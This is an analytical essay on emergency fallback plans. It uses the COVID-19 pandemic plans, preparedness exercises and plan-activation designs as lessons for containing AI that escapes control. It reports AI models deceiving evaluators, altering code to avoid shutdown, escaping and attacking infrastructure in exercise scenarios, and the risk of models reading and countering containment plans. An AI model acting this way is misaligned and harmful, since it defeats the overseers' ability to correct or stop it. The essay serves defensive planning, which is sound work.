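"Ready for flu, ready for anything" fits the second description well. But the influenza strategy as a whole was more than a fantasy, since local forums that used it in Cygnus found it a solid basis for organizing their response. A plan can be workable for one emergency and a fantasy for another, and it is most likely to mislead people when the workable part is good.

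AI companies have the same incentive as the oil companies, because they want permission to build systems that nobody has had to contain on a large scale. If a company promises in its plan to cut off an escaped model within an hour, a regulator should ask when the company last did it, with what model, and how long it took.

An exercise is the obvious way to expose a fantasy document, but it can also add to the reassurance the document gives. The inquiry concluded that British governments had focused on holding exercises and writing reports, which had become "an end in themselves".

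### Do exercises improve the response?

Reviews of the research offer weak support for exercises. In 2004, Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff. Most of the studies had serious flaws, but they suggested that drills teach staff the procedures and expose problems. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises. Participants tended to report knowing more and feeling better prepared, but there was little evidence on whether their organizations later did better in a real emergency.

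That evidence is hard to get, because severe emergencies are rare and the organizations that practise most are probably better run to begin with. Feeling better prepared is also a poor measure, because an exercise that raises confidence without closing the gaps may leave leaders worse off than before.

Military history supports the same conclusion as the British record. The Internal Look exercise led straight into the real operation and helped with it, while Desert Crossing changed very little because the civilian departments did not act on its findings.

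Governments also hold more exercises than they can learn from. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) counted 74 multi-agency American exercises for biological emergencies from 2009 to 2019. It also examined 19 reports, 11 on exercises and 8 on real outbreaks, which contained more than 500 separate findings, or about 26 per report. At that rate, 74 exercises would produce roughly 1,900 findings.

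No government can fix 1,900 problems, but many of them are probably the same few problems described differently. Identifying those few requires reading the reports together, which GAO found that the agencies did not routinely do. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) reported the same failing again after the pandemic.

### RAND's robot insurgency

Most AI exercises so far have been used to work out what a plan would need, because there is seldom a finished plan to test. Smith and colleagues at RAND ran their Robot Insurgency scenario four times from spring 2025. Each run was designed for 10 to 16 people, took two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting.

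The scenario has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack takes over driverless vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, investigators have found that the attackers are AI agents acting on their own. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread around the world and begun to take control of factories.

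The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A wrong guess would be hard to reverse, because a government can't easily mobilize against China and share its network defences with China in the same week.

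The players asked for a faster way to identify an attacker. That would help, but identification took a week in the scenario, and the escaped model in the earlier example was out of reach in 16 hours. The players' other idea is more useful for a planner. It was to look for steps that make sense whoever is to blame, such as isolating data centres that may be compromised and strengthening the defences of power and water systems. An AI plan could put those steps on its first page and the branches for different attackers after them.

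The players asked for a response plan, which the United States lacked. They also asked for a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, and for communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised. In two of the runs, players discussed what to tell the public but could not agree. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

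These results are informed opinions, mostly from researchers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. The exercise also couldn't show whether any of the measures would work, because no engineer had to shut anything down. But it is short and cheap enough to repeat, and RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing pieces supplied, such as a quick way to identify the attacker or a draft playbook for players to criticize. If the players still can't agree on a response once they know who attacked, identifying the attacker was not the main problem.

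### Companies rehearse the aftermath

In a different kind of exercise, executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what the public and politicians would do after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

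OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, but said the scenarios "are not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

According to Curi, the planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They expected obstacles, including a Congress that doesn't understand the technology, an economy that depends on building data centres, and models that anyone can already download. They are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress. Executives know that regulation can't pass now, and they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster.

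The health department's report on Crimson Contagion recommended, with good reason, that future exercises include the political side of managing a pandemic. Officials who have never thought about public anger will handle it badly. It also makes sense for companies to explain their technology before a crisis rather than during one. But a company that rehearses the aftermath is partly practising how to protect itself. If governments don't hold their own exercises, the companies whose product caused the harm will be the only ones with a worked-out proposal the day after.

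The article describes only part of what the companies do, and OpenAI's statement could cover exercises on stopping an attack as well as on surviving the reaction to it. To find out whether a company practices stopping an attack, a regulator could ask to observe an exercise and ask what the company changed after the last one.

### An owner, a deadline and a retest

Suppose the company with the 16-hour window holds a night exercise. Engineers plant a dummy copy of a model on a rented machine, and the duty team has to find it and cut it off. Confirming the escape takes 9 hours instead of the 6 in the plan, so the whole response takes 17 hours, one hour longer than the window. The exercise also reveals two other faults.

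| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the five cloud companies did not answer the phone | Head of the duty office | Two weeks | Ring all five on another night, without warning |
| Confirming the escape took 9 hours | Head of security | Two months | Plant a new dummy copy and time the team |
| Nobody had the power to make a foreign provider act | The government's lawyer for AI emergencies | Six months | Send the provider a mock order and see whether it would comply |

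The owner needs the authority and money to fix the problem. If the problem belongs to another organization, as with the foreign provider, that organization has to accept the task in writing; otherwise nobody is responsible for fixing it. An owner who is waiting for somebody else's document, as Wales was, should have to say so by a fixed date and propose a way to go ahead without it.

If nobody has fixed a fault by its deadline, the finding should go automatically to the leader, who can provide more money, extend the deadline once, or sign a statement that the organization accepts the gap. Until somebody fixes the fault, the plan should include a workaround. While confirmation remains slow, for example, the duty officer could freeze suspicious accounts before the team is certain.

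Someone other than the owner should run the retest, and a finding should be closed only when the retest succeeds. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a finding gets an owner with enough authority, an 80% chance that the owner then finishes the work, and an 80% chance that the finished work solves the problem. Without a retest, 51% of findings end up fixed, or about 11 of 22. If a retest catches all the failures and each gets a second attempt with the same odds, 76% end up fixed, or about 17 of 22.

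The retest should also change some of the details, because people who have seen a scenario remember the answers. Hallett recommends that outside experts challenge the design of national pandemic exercises and that the UK hold one at least every three years. By June 2025 the UK Government had marked neither that recommendation nor the one on publishing exercise findings as closed. Three years is too long for AI, since each new model may shorten the 16 hours. A company could run a two-hour tabletop exercise before every major release and a night exercise with a dummy copy twice a year. At least one of these exercises could start with a single ambiguous alert that the duty officer might reasonably ignore.

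## Putting the plan into use: the pandemic plans of 2020

Governments received a real alert of this ambiguous kind on 31 December 2019, when health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases with no known cause. The White House already had instructions for such an alert in the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats*, which the National Security Council (NSC) had written in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Few people outside the government knew about the 69-page document until Politico published it in full in March 2020, when American hospitals were already running short of masks.

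### Inside the playbook

A playbook lists the questions, decisions and responsible agencies for each stage of an emergency. Half of this one covers outbreaks abroad, and half covers outbreaks in the United States. Staff put each stage's questions to the named agencies and use the answers to prepare the decisions. Many of the decisions go to a particular level of the NSC system, which runs from working groups of officials through deputy secretaries and the cabinet to the president.

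At the "credible threat" stage of a foreign outbreak, for example, staff ask the health department and others how much they trust the case count and whether the foreign government is sharing its data. Officials then decide whether to monitor the outbreak, investigate it or offer help. They also decide whether to ask Congress for money, a decision the plan recommends making early. These were good questions for January 2020, when China's official count was far too low.

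The domestic half has a trigger for each stage. The dates show roughly when events in 2020 met them.

| Stage | Trigger | Met in 2020 | Decisions at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated threat | One human case, anywhere, of a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | By 9 January | Fill gaps in the states' preparations; consider what to buy |
| Credible threat | Several confirmed cases anywhere | 11 January | Find money; consider travel limits and a public health emergency |
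| First response stage | Sustained spread between people anywhere, or a declared public health emergency | 20–31 January | Buy and distribute protective equipment; speed up approval of tests and drugs |
| Second response stage | Rising US cases, or a state that needs help | Early March | Draw on the national stockpile; direct factories' output |
| Third response stage | Long disruption of services, or a presidential disaster declaration | 13 March | Keep essential services running |

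Meeting a trigger only starts a discussion. The playbook includes a protocol for calling the agencies together, but it sets few deadlines and has no rule for what happens if a committee meets and decides nothing. It is also inconsistent about how binding it is, describing the tables of triggers as "guidance for discussion" on one page and saying on the next that they "govern" American decisions.

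It fitted the event well, though. It put coronaviruses in the same top tier as new influenza viruses and warned that leaders would have to act on incomplete information. Its measures for slowing an epidemic included home isolation, school closures, telework and cancelling large gatherings. It did not include stay-at-home orders for healthy people, so the governors who issued such orders in March 2020 would have found little help in it.

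### Following the masks

The playbook might, for example, have changed the supply of protective equipment for health workers. Its first response stage includes deciding what equipment is needed, buying it and distributing it. That stage began by 31 January, when the health secretary, Alex Azar, declared a public health emergency.

A Texas manufacturer had already contacted the health department on 22 January, offering to restart idle production lines and make about 1.7 million more N95 masks a week. An official replied that the government was not yet close to answering such questions. In early February Azar asked the White House for $2 billion to restock masks and other supplies. According to The Washington Post, the White House had cut this to $500 million when it sent Congress a request later that month. An Associated Press review of purchasing records found that the health department placed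 its first sizeable order for N95 masks, worth $4.8 million, on 12 March and a $173 million order on 21 March. Deliveries did not have to start until the end of April.

So the first order came about six weeks after the start of the stage in which the playbook called for it. If masks ordered on 31 January had taken six weeks to arrive, hospitals would have had them in mid-March, just before the worst weeks in New York. They might have taken longer, because China was keeping most of its own masks in February.

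Even so, the playbook could not have prevented the shortage. Under one of its appendices, officials should consider releasing equipment from the national stockpile if health workers lack it, but the stockpile held only enough N95 masks for about 30 hours of a severe pandemic. Such a pandemic requires roughly 67 million masks a week, and the Texan lines would have added less than 3% of that. An early order would still have helped some hospitals for some weeks.

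### The plans that replaced it

When Politico published the playbook, an NSC official replied that it was dated and that newer biodefense policies had superseded it. In May the White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, called the old plan insufficient and said the administration had written its own in 2018.

The administration did have newer plans, including a Biological Incident Annex from January 2017, the month the government changed hands, and a Pandemic Crisis Action Plan from January 2018. But the NSC staff had drawn on earlier versions of both for the domestic half of the playbook, which they meant to complement such plans. The newer plans mainly set out how federal agencies work together in a response. The playbook helped White House staff work out which decisions to put to the president and when, and nobody seems to have replaced that part.

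A new administration is entitled to discard its predecessor's playbook, so it is fairer to judge it by whether it used its own plan in time. Officials were late in adapting the 2018 plan to COVID-19, in a document of about 100 pages dated 13 March 2020, six weeks after Azar's declaration. It realistically assumed that the pandemic would last 18 months or longer, could come in several waves and would cause serious shortages. It also made the health department the lead agency, although Crimson Contagion had shown seven months earlier that the department could not direct the others. Within a week, the White House had dropped this central arrangement and given the lead to FEMA, the disaster agency.

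### Britain's lost month

Britain's ministers began with more faith in their plan and acted no faster. Hallett's *Module 2 Report* for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which covers decisions from 2020 to 2022, calls February 2020 "a lost month". Ministers knew that in the reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus. They relied in part on assurances that the country was well prepared. The inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says these assurances came from the health department and were misleading. Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair a meeting of the government's emergency committee until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine.

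The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. It had never planned for a lockdown and had no strategy for ending one. According to Hallett, locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

That figure comes from a model and depends on how people would have behaved without an order, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. If infections double every three and a half days, a government that waits a week has four times as many to deal with. Hallett also thinks that if the advice of 16 March had come sooner, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

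The government's decision-making structures were also unsuitable. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) describes how the government had built its crisis committees for short emergencies. Its scientific advisory group, SAGE, met 105 times in two years. Ministers set up new committees in mid-March and replaced them in May. In between, the chief scientific adviser was unsure how scientific advice was reaching some of the March committees.

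### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and the United States each confirmed their first case on 20 January, and Taiwan did so a day later.

| | Rank for preparedness in 2019 | Confirmed deaths by the end of 2020 | Deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st | About 350,000 | About 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | 2nd | About 73,500 | About 1,100 |
| South Korea | 9th | About 900 | About 17 |
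| Taiwan | Not ranked | 7 | 0.3 |

Taiwan had set up a national health command centre after SARS. Its officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan on 31 December, the day of the first report. They activated the epidemic command centre on 20 January, before Taiwan had a case, which was easier because they could start at the lowest of three levels. They banned mask exports on 24 January, began rationing masks two weeks later and paid for new production lines. They did not raise the centre to its highest level until 27 February.

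South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015, when the disease killed 38 people and the government at first refused to name the affected hospitals. It then changed the law so regulators could approve tests quickly in an emergency. In December 2019 its disease specialists held a tabletop exercise about a family who return from China with an unknown pneumonia. On 27 January 2020, with four confirmed cases, officials called test makers to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval. They approved the first test a week later.

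President Moon Jae-in was no more far-sighted than other leaders. On 13 February he told business leaders that the outbreak would soon be over, but within days a large cluster appeared in Daegu. By then health officials had raised the alert level twice and test makers were already producing kits, so his optimism did less damage than it might have.

These two countries may not be a fair comparison. Both had recent, painful experience of a coronavirus, both could control arrivals more easily than most European countries, and South Koreans accepted contact tracing with phone and bank card records, which many Americans would have resisted. Early activation also did not protect Taiwan forever. An outbreak began there in May 2021, when few people had been vaccinated, and about 850 people had died by the end of that year. But the two cases show that a government could act in January on the information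 available then.

### Did prepared countries do better?

The ranks in the table come from the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The index came out in October 2019, weeks before the pandemic began. *Explaining covid-19 performance*, a BMJ article, says the two top scorers "have done spectacularly badly".

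Two countries prove little, but larger comparisons also looked bad for the index. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role in Shaping National COVID‑19* *Response Capacities*, reviewed 12 studies of mortality. Seven found more deaths in countries with higher scores, three found fewer and three found no clear link. (One study counts twice, because the relationship reversed after 2021.)

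Part of this is an illusion. High-scoring countries tend to be rich and have many old people, whom COVID-19 was far more likely to kill. They also record a larger share of their deaths. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but one records 90% of the deaths and the other 45%. The death rate will appear twice as high in the country with better records. This effect is real, at least for infections. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that each 10% rise in the index went with a 15% rise in the share of infections that a country recorded.

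Two studies tried to correct for these problems and disagreed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries, adjusting for age, income, altitude and other factors. It found no meaningful association between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust was more strongly associated with infection rates. If that link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented 40% of infections.

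Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*, estimated how many more people than usual had died in 183 countries and compared the results with the countries' scores on the index. Higher scores went with slightly more deaths before they adjusted for age (a correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one), but with fewer deaths afterwards (−0.39). The second result held after they adjusted for income, but disappeared when they used death estimates from WHO or The Economist. Several of the researchers had helped produce the index.

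Even at face value, a correlation of −0.39 means that the index accounts for only about 15% of the differences between countries. Its separate parts are more informative. The score for exercising response plans was weakly correlated with deaths (−0.12), and the score for emergency response operations was almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Government effectiveness, a measure of how well a government makes and carries out policy, had a much stronger correlation (−0.60). The index covers whether a country has laboratories, laws and plans, but not whether a president will use them early in a pandemic. The United States ranked only 41st of 57 rich countries on age-adjusted deaths.

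### Why did the plans fail?

American leaders made several of the playbook's decisions on time without using it, so the popular explanation that they ignored a good plan is only partly right. On 31 January, for example, Azar made his declaration and the White House announced limits on travel from China. Leaders mostly put off decisions that would cost a lot of money or imply that the virus would spread at home. If they had opened the playbook, they would have faced those decisions earlier, though the request for $2 billion suggests that they might have made the same choices.

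Another explanation, that the plans did not fit the virus, doesn't explain why both countries were slow to decide to act. Britain's strategy was written for influenza, but the American playbook named coronaviruses and the response was still late. The poor fit did limit what British ministers could do once they had decided.

The lack of working tests and contact tracing explains more of what went wrong. The first American test kits, which the government sent out in early February, gave unreliable results, and regulators did not let most other laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. Hallett found that Britain's inadequate system for testing and tracing made a national lockdown more likely. Leaders needed tests to track the epidemic, and they had few options milder than a lockdown without contact tracers.

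The autumn of 2020 is a good test of this, because by then Britain had many more tests for the virus, better data and months of experience. On 21 September, SAGE advised a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. The prime minister chose weaker measures, and England's second lockdown began 45 days after that advice. The Welsh government waited 18 days after receiving similar advice. Hallett calls the repetition of the spring's failings "inexcusable". Political reluctance is the remaining explanation, since neither a poor fit nor missing equipment can explain much of the repetition.

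This was common in Washington too. Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he had wanted to play the virus down to avoid causing a panic.

Some evidence suggests that a plan could have overcome such reluctance. Scotland's government brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a national lockdown until the winter. And in February 2021 Johnson, who had resisted the circuit breaker, published a plan for leaving the third lockdown in four steps. The steps were at least five weeks apart, and each depended on four published tests. When the Delta variant spread, he postponed the last step by four weeks. Vaccines made waiting easier, because each week of delay protected more people. But he had also announced the conditions in advance, so postponing looked like keeping to the plan.

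It therefore seems that both governments acted late mainly because they were reluctant to act, and had such poor options when they did mainly because they lacked tests and masks. A better plan would have helped most if it had made it harder to do nothing.

### Three ways to activate a plan

Both countries left activation entirely to their leaders. A plan of this kind lets leaders decide not to act without saying so openly, because they can delay instead. The UK inquiry observes, in the summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), that putting off a decision "is in itself a decision not to intervene".

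At the other extreme, a plan can take effect automatically. In March 2021 Germany's state governments agreed to an "emergency brake" that would bring restrictions back wherever weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days. Several states passed the threshold but did not apply the brake. In April the federal parliament made it automatic until the end of June, with night curfews and limits on gatherings. Infections soon fell, although vaccination and warmer weather probably contributed. A drawback of the automatic rule was that a district with one large outbreak in a single factory could face the same restrictions as a district where the virus was widespread.

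Under a third design, the plan starts unless the leader stops it. Congress created a version of this in 1988 to close unneeded military bases. Its members agreed that closures were necessary, but each opposed them in their own district. An independent commission draws up a list of bases, and once the executive branch approves it, the closures go ahead unless Congress votes down the whole list within 45 days. Congress has not voted down any of the five lists so far.

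To compare the designs, suppose a trigger goes off 100 times, 20 times in a real emergency and 80 times in a false alarm. If a leader has to start the plan, assume the leader does so in 50% of the real emergencies and 10% of the false alarms. If the plan starts automatically and a leader has to stop it, assume the leader does so in 10% of the real emergencies and 70% of the false alarms.

| Design | Real emergencies missed | Needless activations |
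|---|---|---|
| Left to the leader | 10 | 8 |
| Automatic unless vetoed | 2 | 24 |
| Automatic | 0 | 80 |

With these invented figures, leaving the decision to the leader is best if missing an emergency does less than twice as much harm as a needless activation. The veto is best if missing an emergency does 2 to 28 times as much harm, and the automatic plan is best above that. So a minor, reversible step against a severe danger, such as an hour's pause in training, should be automatic, but a national lockdown or a shutdown of many data centres should not be.

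A leader who vetoes the plan should have to give signed, written reasons, and the veto should lapse after a few days so that the leader has to reconsider. If the leader could stop the plan just by telling an aide to hold off, it would work like an ordinary plan.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies face the same choice when they promise to stop. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, was close to the automatic design. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

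Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment. Under its appendix on competitors, Anthropic promises to delay development only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of a catastrophe is significant. Instead of the old commitment, the company publishes safety goals and risk reports, with provision for outside review, and recommends standards for the whole industry.

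Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more open to scrutiny. In a TIME article quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company's fuller argument is that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models. The company also found that its tests often could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which makes an automatic trigger hard to operate.

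Critics reply that a promise to stop matters only when stopping requires a sacrifice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic's argument is much stronger for a long pause than for a short one. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose about 15% of its lead in a two-week pause, but all of it in a three-month one. OpenAI paused for two weeks in July without waiting for its rivals, but its models had already attacked another company by then, so this is weak evidence that a company would stop on a warning alone.

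The condition about rivals is also flawed because no company can be confident that it leads in a close race. If every developer adopted this policy, none would have to slow down in such a race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Each company also judges for itself whether it is ahead. It has a strong commercial reason to conclude that it isn't ahead when the promise would require it to slow down, and to tell investors that it is.

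In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly and gave its reasons. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four updates between April and 8 July, and that version still has the appendix on competitors.

A company could combine the designs by using a different one for each length of pause. A failed safety test would automatically stop the training run for a day or two. The pause would then continue for up to a month unless the board signed a veto and sent its reasons to a regulator. Only a pause longer than a month would depend on what competitors were doing, and an outside body with access to several companies' test results would judge who was ahead. The company would tell its rivals and the government as soon as a long pause looked likely, so that they could join it.

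None of this would bind a company that can change the rules whenever they become inconvenient. Germany's brake and the American base closures rested on laws, while Anthropic's pledge lasted 29 months before the company dropped it. Until there is a law, a company could at least promise to give six months' notice before weakening any trigger, and not to apply the change to models already in training.

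## Checking an AI fallback plan against this record

The lessons from epidemics, wars and base closures are useful for AI only as far as an AI emergency would resemble those cases. It would differ in at least six ways, some of which make the lessons more important and others of which make them harder to follow.

### Six differences

An AI emergency may allow only hours to respond, rather than the weeks an epidemic allows. In 1990 the Americans had months to write the sequel their plan lacked, but a company with a 16-hour window would not have time to do that. Working backwards from the cut-off and authorizing the first step in advance therefore matter much more. The 1976 advice to commit in stages and look at the evidence between them becomes harder to follow, because the second stage may be due before any evidence arrives.

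However, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions. In that case, no particular day would give anyone a reason to open the plan. It could fall out of use much as Britain's ministerial committee on threats did, which stopped meeting without anyone deciding that it should. The plan therefore needs fixed dates on which somebody has to check whether a slow emergency is under way.

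An AI system might read a containment plan and act against it, which a virus can't do with a pandemic plan. IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026), an interview with three of the institute's researchers, describes models in research settings that deceive evaluators or change code to avoid a shutdown. This falls short of defeating a real containment plan, but a company may well store its plan on a network that its models can use. The military cases are therefore a better guide here than the medical ones. The Greenbrier bunker, for example, lost its value once outsiders knew where it was. Companies should keep contact lists, cut-off methods and the tests for detecting a trigger off any system a model can reach, even if the trigger itself is public. Exercises are a little less useful than usual, because a dummy copy doesn't hide as a real model might.

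Private companies own most of what a government would need in an AI emergency, including the models and the knowledge of how they work. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, shows how this limits outsiders. METR had close access to Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material, but the public couldn't fully check them.

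Private ownership of advanced AI strengthens the lesson from the insurers in 1976 that private parties should agree to their part before the emergency. It also means a government office can have a stable staff and an up-to-date plan and still not know what a company has built. Private ownership does help in one respect, because a company can stop its own training run without asking anyone.

Rivalry makes a pause harder to justify. Vaccinating people against swine flu didn't let another country overtake the United States, but a company that stops training may lose its lead, and a rival may build the same dangerous system anyway. Both effects raise the chance of disaster needed to justify acting. For the earlier measure, that threshold was 4%. If rivals carry on and halve the harm a pause prevents, it rises to 8%. If the lost ground also doubles the loss from pausing, it rises to 16%. Rivalry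 therefore weakens the case for a long pause by one company and strengthens the case for laws and for draft agreements with rivals.

Responders may also depend on AI. Suppose a security team normally searches its logs with the same model that has escaped. The team can't trust the results, but without the model it may search too slowly. It isn't clear how useful AI already is to emergency services. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, leaves open whether large language models can effectively support such work, but suggests a free national programme to teach emergency managers about AI. If governments do this, dependence could grow before anyone knows how much the tools help. Such dependence is a further reason to build resilience and to switch the AI off occasionally to see whether people can work without it. It also weakens the case for the most drastic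 measures, since shutting down many data centres could leave the people managing the shutdown unable to do their jobs.

The last difference is that AI planners have few past cases to study. Influenza planners in 2011 could look back on the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, while AI planners have two escapes at OpenAI and some smaller incidents. Officials also have to act without a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control", as Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out, although the term already appears in California's SB 53.

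With so few cases, nobody can look up the chance of disaster, so lessons that rely on known rates, including the threshold rule, become weaker. It also makes more sense to plan by capability than for particular emergencies, and planners have to get some of the missing experience from exercises. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members.

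### How quickly a plan goes out of date

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, now put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. At the old rate, horizons would grow about threefold in a year. At the new one they grow tenfold:

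2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

Hallett allows three years between reassessments. At the current rate, horizons would double ten times in that period, roughly a thousandfold increase. Nobody should take that number literally, but it suggests that assumptions about AI will not last three years. A planner who wants no more than one doubling between reviews needs three or four reviews a year.

A longer horizon doesn't shorten the escape window in proportion. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work. A tenfold increase in the horizon is a reason to re-estimate the 16-hour window, and the new estimate might be 12 hours or 2.

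The doubling time also seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time too. The estimate is still good enough for deciding how often to review a plan.

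METR's time-horizon measurements are not good enough for a trigger set at a particular horizon. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using, and it had not published a horizon for some recent models, including GPT-5.5. A government that had set a trigger at 20 hours the previous winter could not have told by May whether a model had met it. METR has since moved to harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours.

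Forecasts don't solve this problem. The forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, revisits a forecast made a month earlier that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The longest at the time was about five hours. A new model soon reached about 12, and the forecaster concluded that the estimate had been too low. November's 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though it was measured on different tasks, so the forecaster may have been wrong to call the estimate too low.

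The pace of AI progress could rise further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's study of Anthropic found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of that increase to AI doing AI research. A fallback plan should therefore require a review after every major model as well as on fixed dates.

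### Quiet successes

Another weakness of the historical cases as evidence is that most of them are failures. Governments hold inquiries into disasters, but when a plan works, the event may stay so small that nobody writes about it.

Suppose organizations use 100 fallback plans and 70 work. If 90% of the failures lead to an inquiry or a book, but only 10% of the successes do, a historian will find 27 failures and 7 successes. About four in five of the recorded cases will be failures, even though most of the plans worked.

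So the record can't show how often fallback plans fail. It is also weak evidence that a fault in a failed plan caused the failure. Officials wrote vague recommendations after Exercise Cygnus, but officials elsewhere may have written equally vague ones and then coped well. To find out whether the vagueness mattered, a researcher would also need to study cases where nothing went wrong.

The record is much better for learning how a particular plan broke down. The health department ordered masks six weeks after the playbook's stage for buying them had begun, and that would be true no matter how many other governments had ordered theirs on time. The few recorded successes also help, because they include measures that other governments lacked when they needed them. Schwarzkopf's staff had rehearsed their draft, Taiwan had a standing command centre, and South Korea had already changed its law on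 approving tests. However, historians noticed these successes partly because they were striking.

AI companies and governments could keep a better record from now on by logging every alert, including those that came to nothing, and every successful use of part of a plan. If freezing a cloud account stopped a small escape in twenty minutes, that would be valuable evidence, but the company involved currently has little reason to report it.

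### A one-page checklist

The checklist below has one line for each part of a plan. A reviewer should ask for evidence that each capability exists, since a well-written section can describe one that nobody has. The exact numbers are judgments, and a planner could reasonably choose others.

| Item | Evidence that counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Emergencies covered | A dated set of short scenarios, spread across written axes, including some that the drafters think unlikely |
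| Branches | A list of assumptions, with another course of action and a decision point for each one whose failure would wreck the plan |
| Graded options | At least three measures short of a full shutdown, each tied to a level of danger |
| Trigger | Two people who apply it separately to ten past incidents agree on at least nine, and it can be met before anyone is harmed |
| Review points | Written conditions for going ahead and for turning back, and a date within four months for reviewing the plan itself |
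| False-alarm cost | An estimate of what each measure costs if the danger isn't real, and of who would pay |
| Owner | A named person who answers the phone, with a deputy, a budget and access to the leader |
| Means | A test result from the past year for the staff, legal powers, contacts and tools |
| Exercises | A report on an exercise that began before anyone had declared an emergency, with each fault closed only after a retest |
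| Activation | A named decision-maker, a deadline, and a rule for what happens if that person does nothing |

No published proposal could meet every item, because some of the evidence exists only inside an organization that has adopted a plan. Below, "met" means a proposal supplies the item or describes what it should contain. "Partly met" means it supplies some of the item or recommends it without details, and "absent" means it does none of these.

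### RAND's report on loss of control

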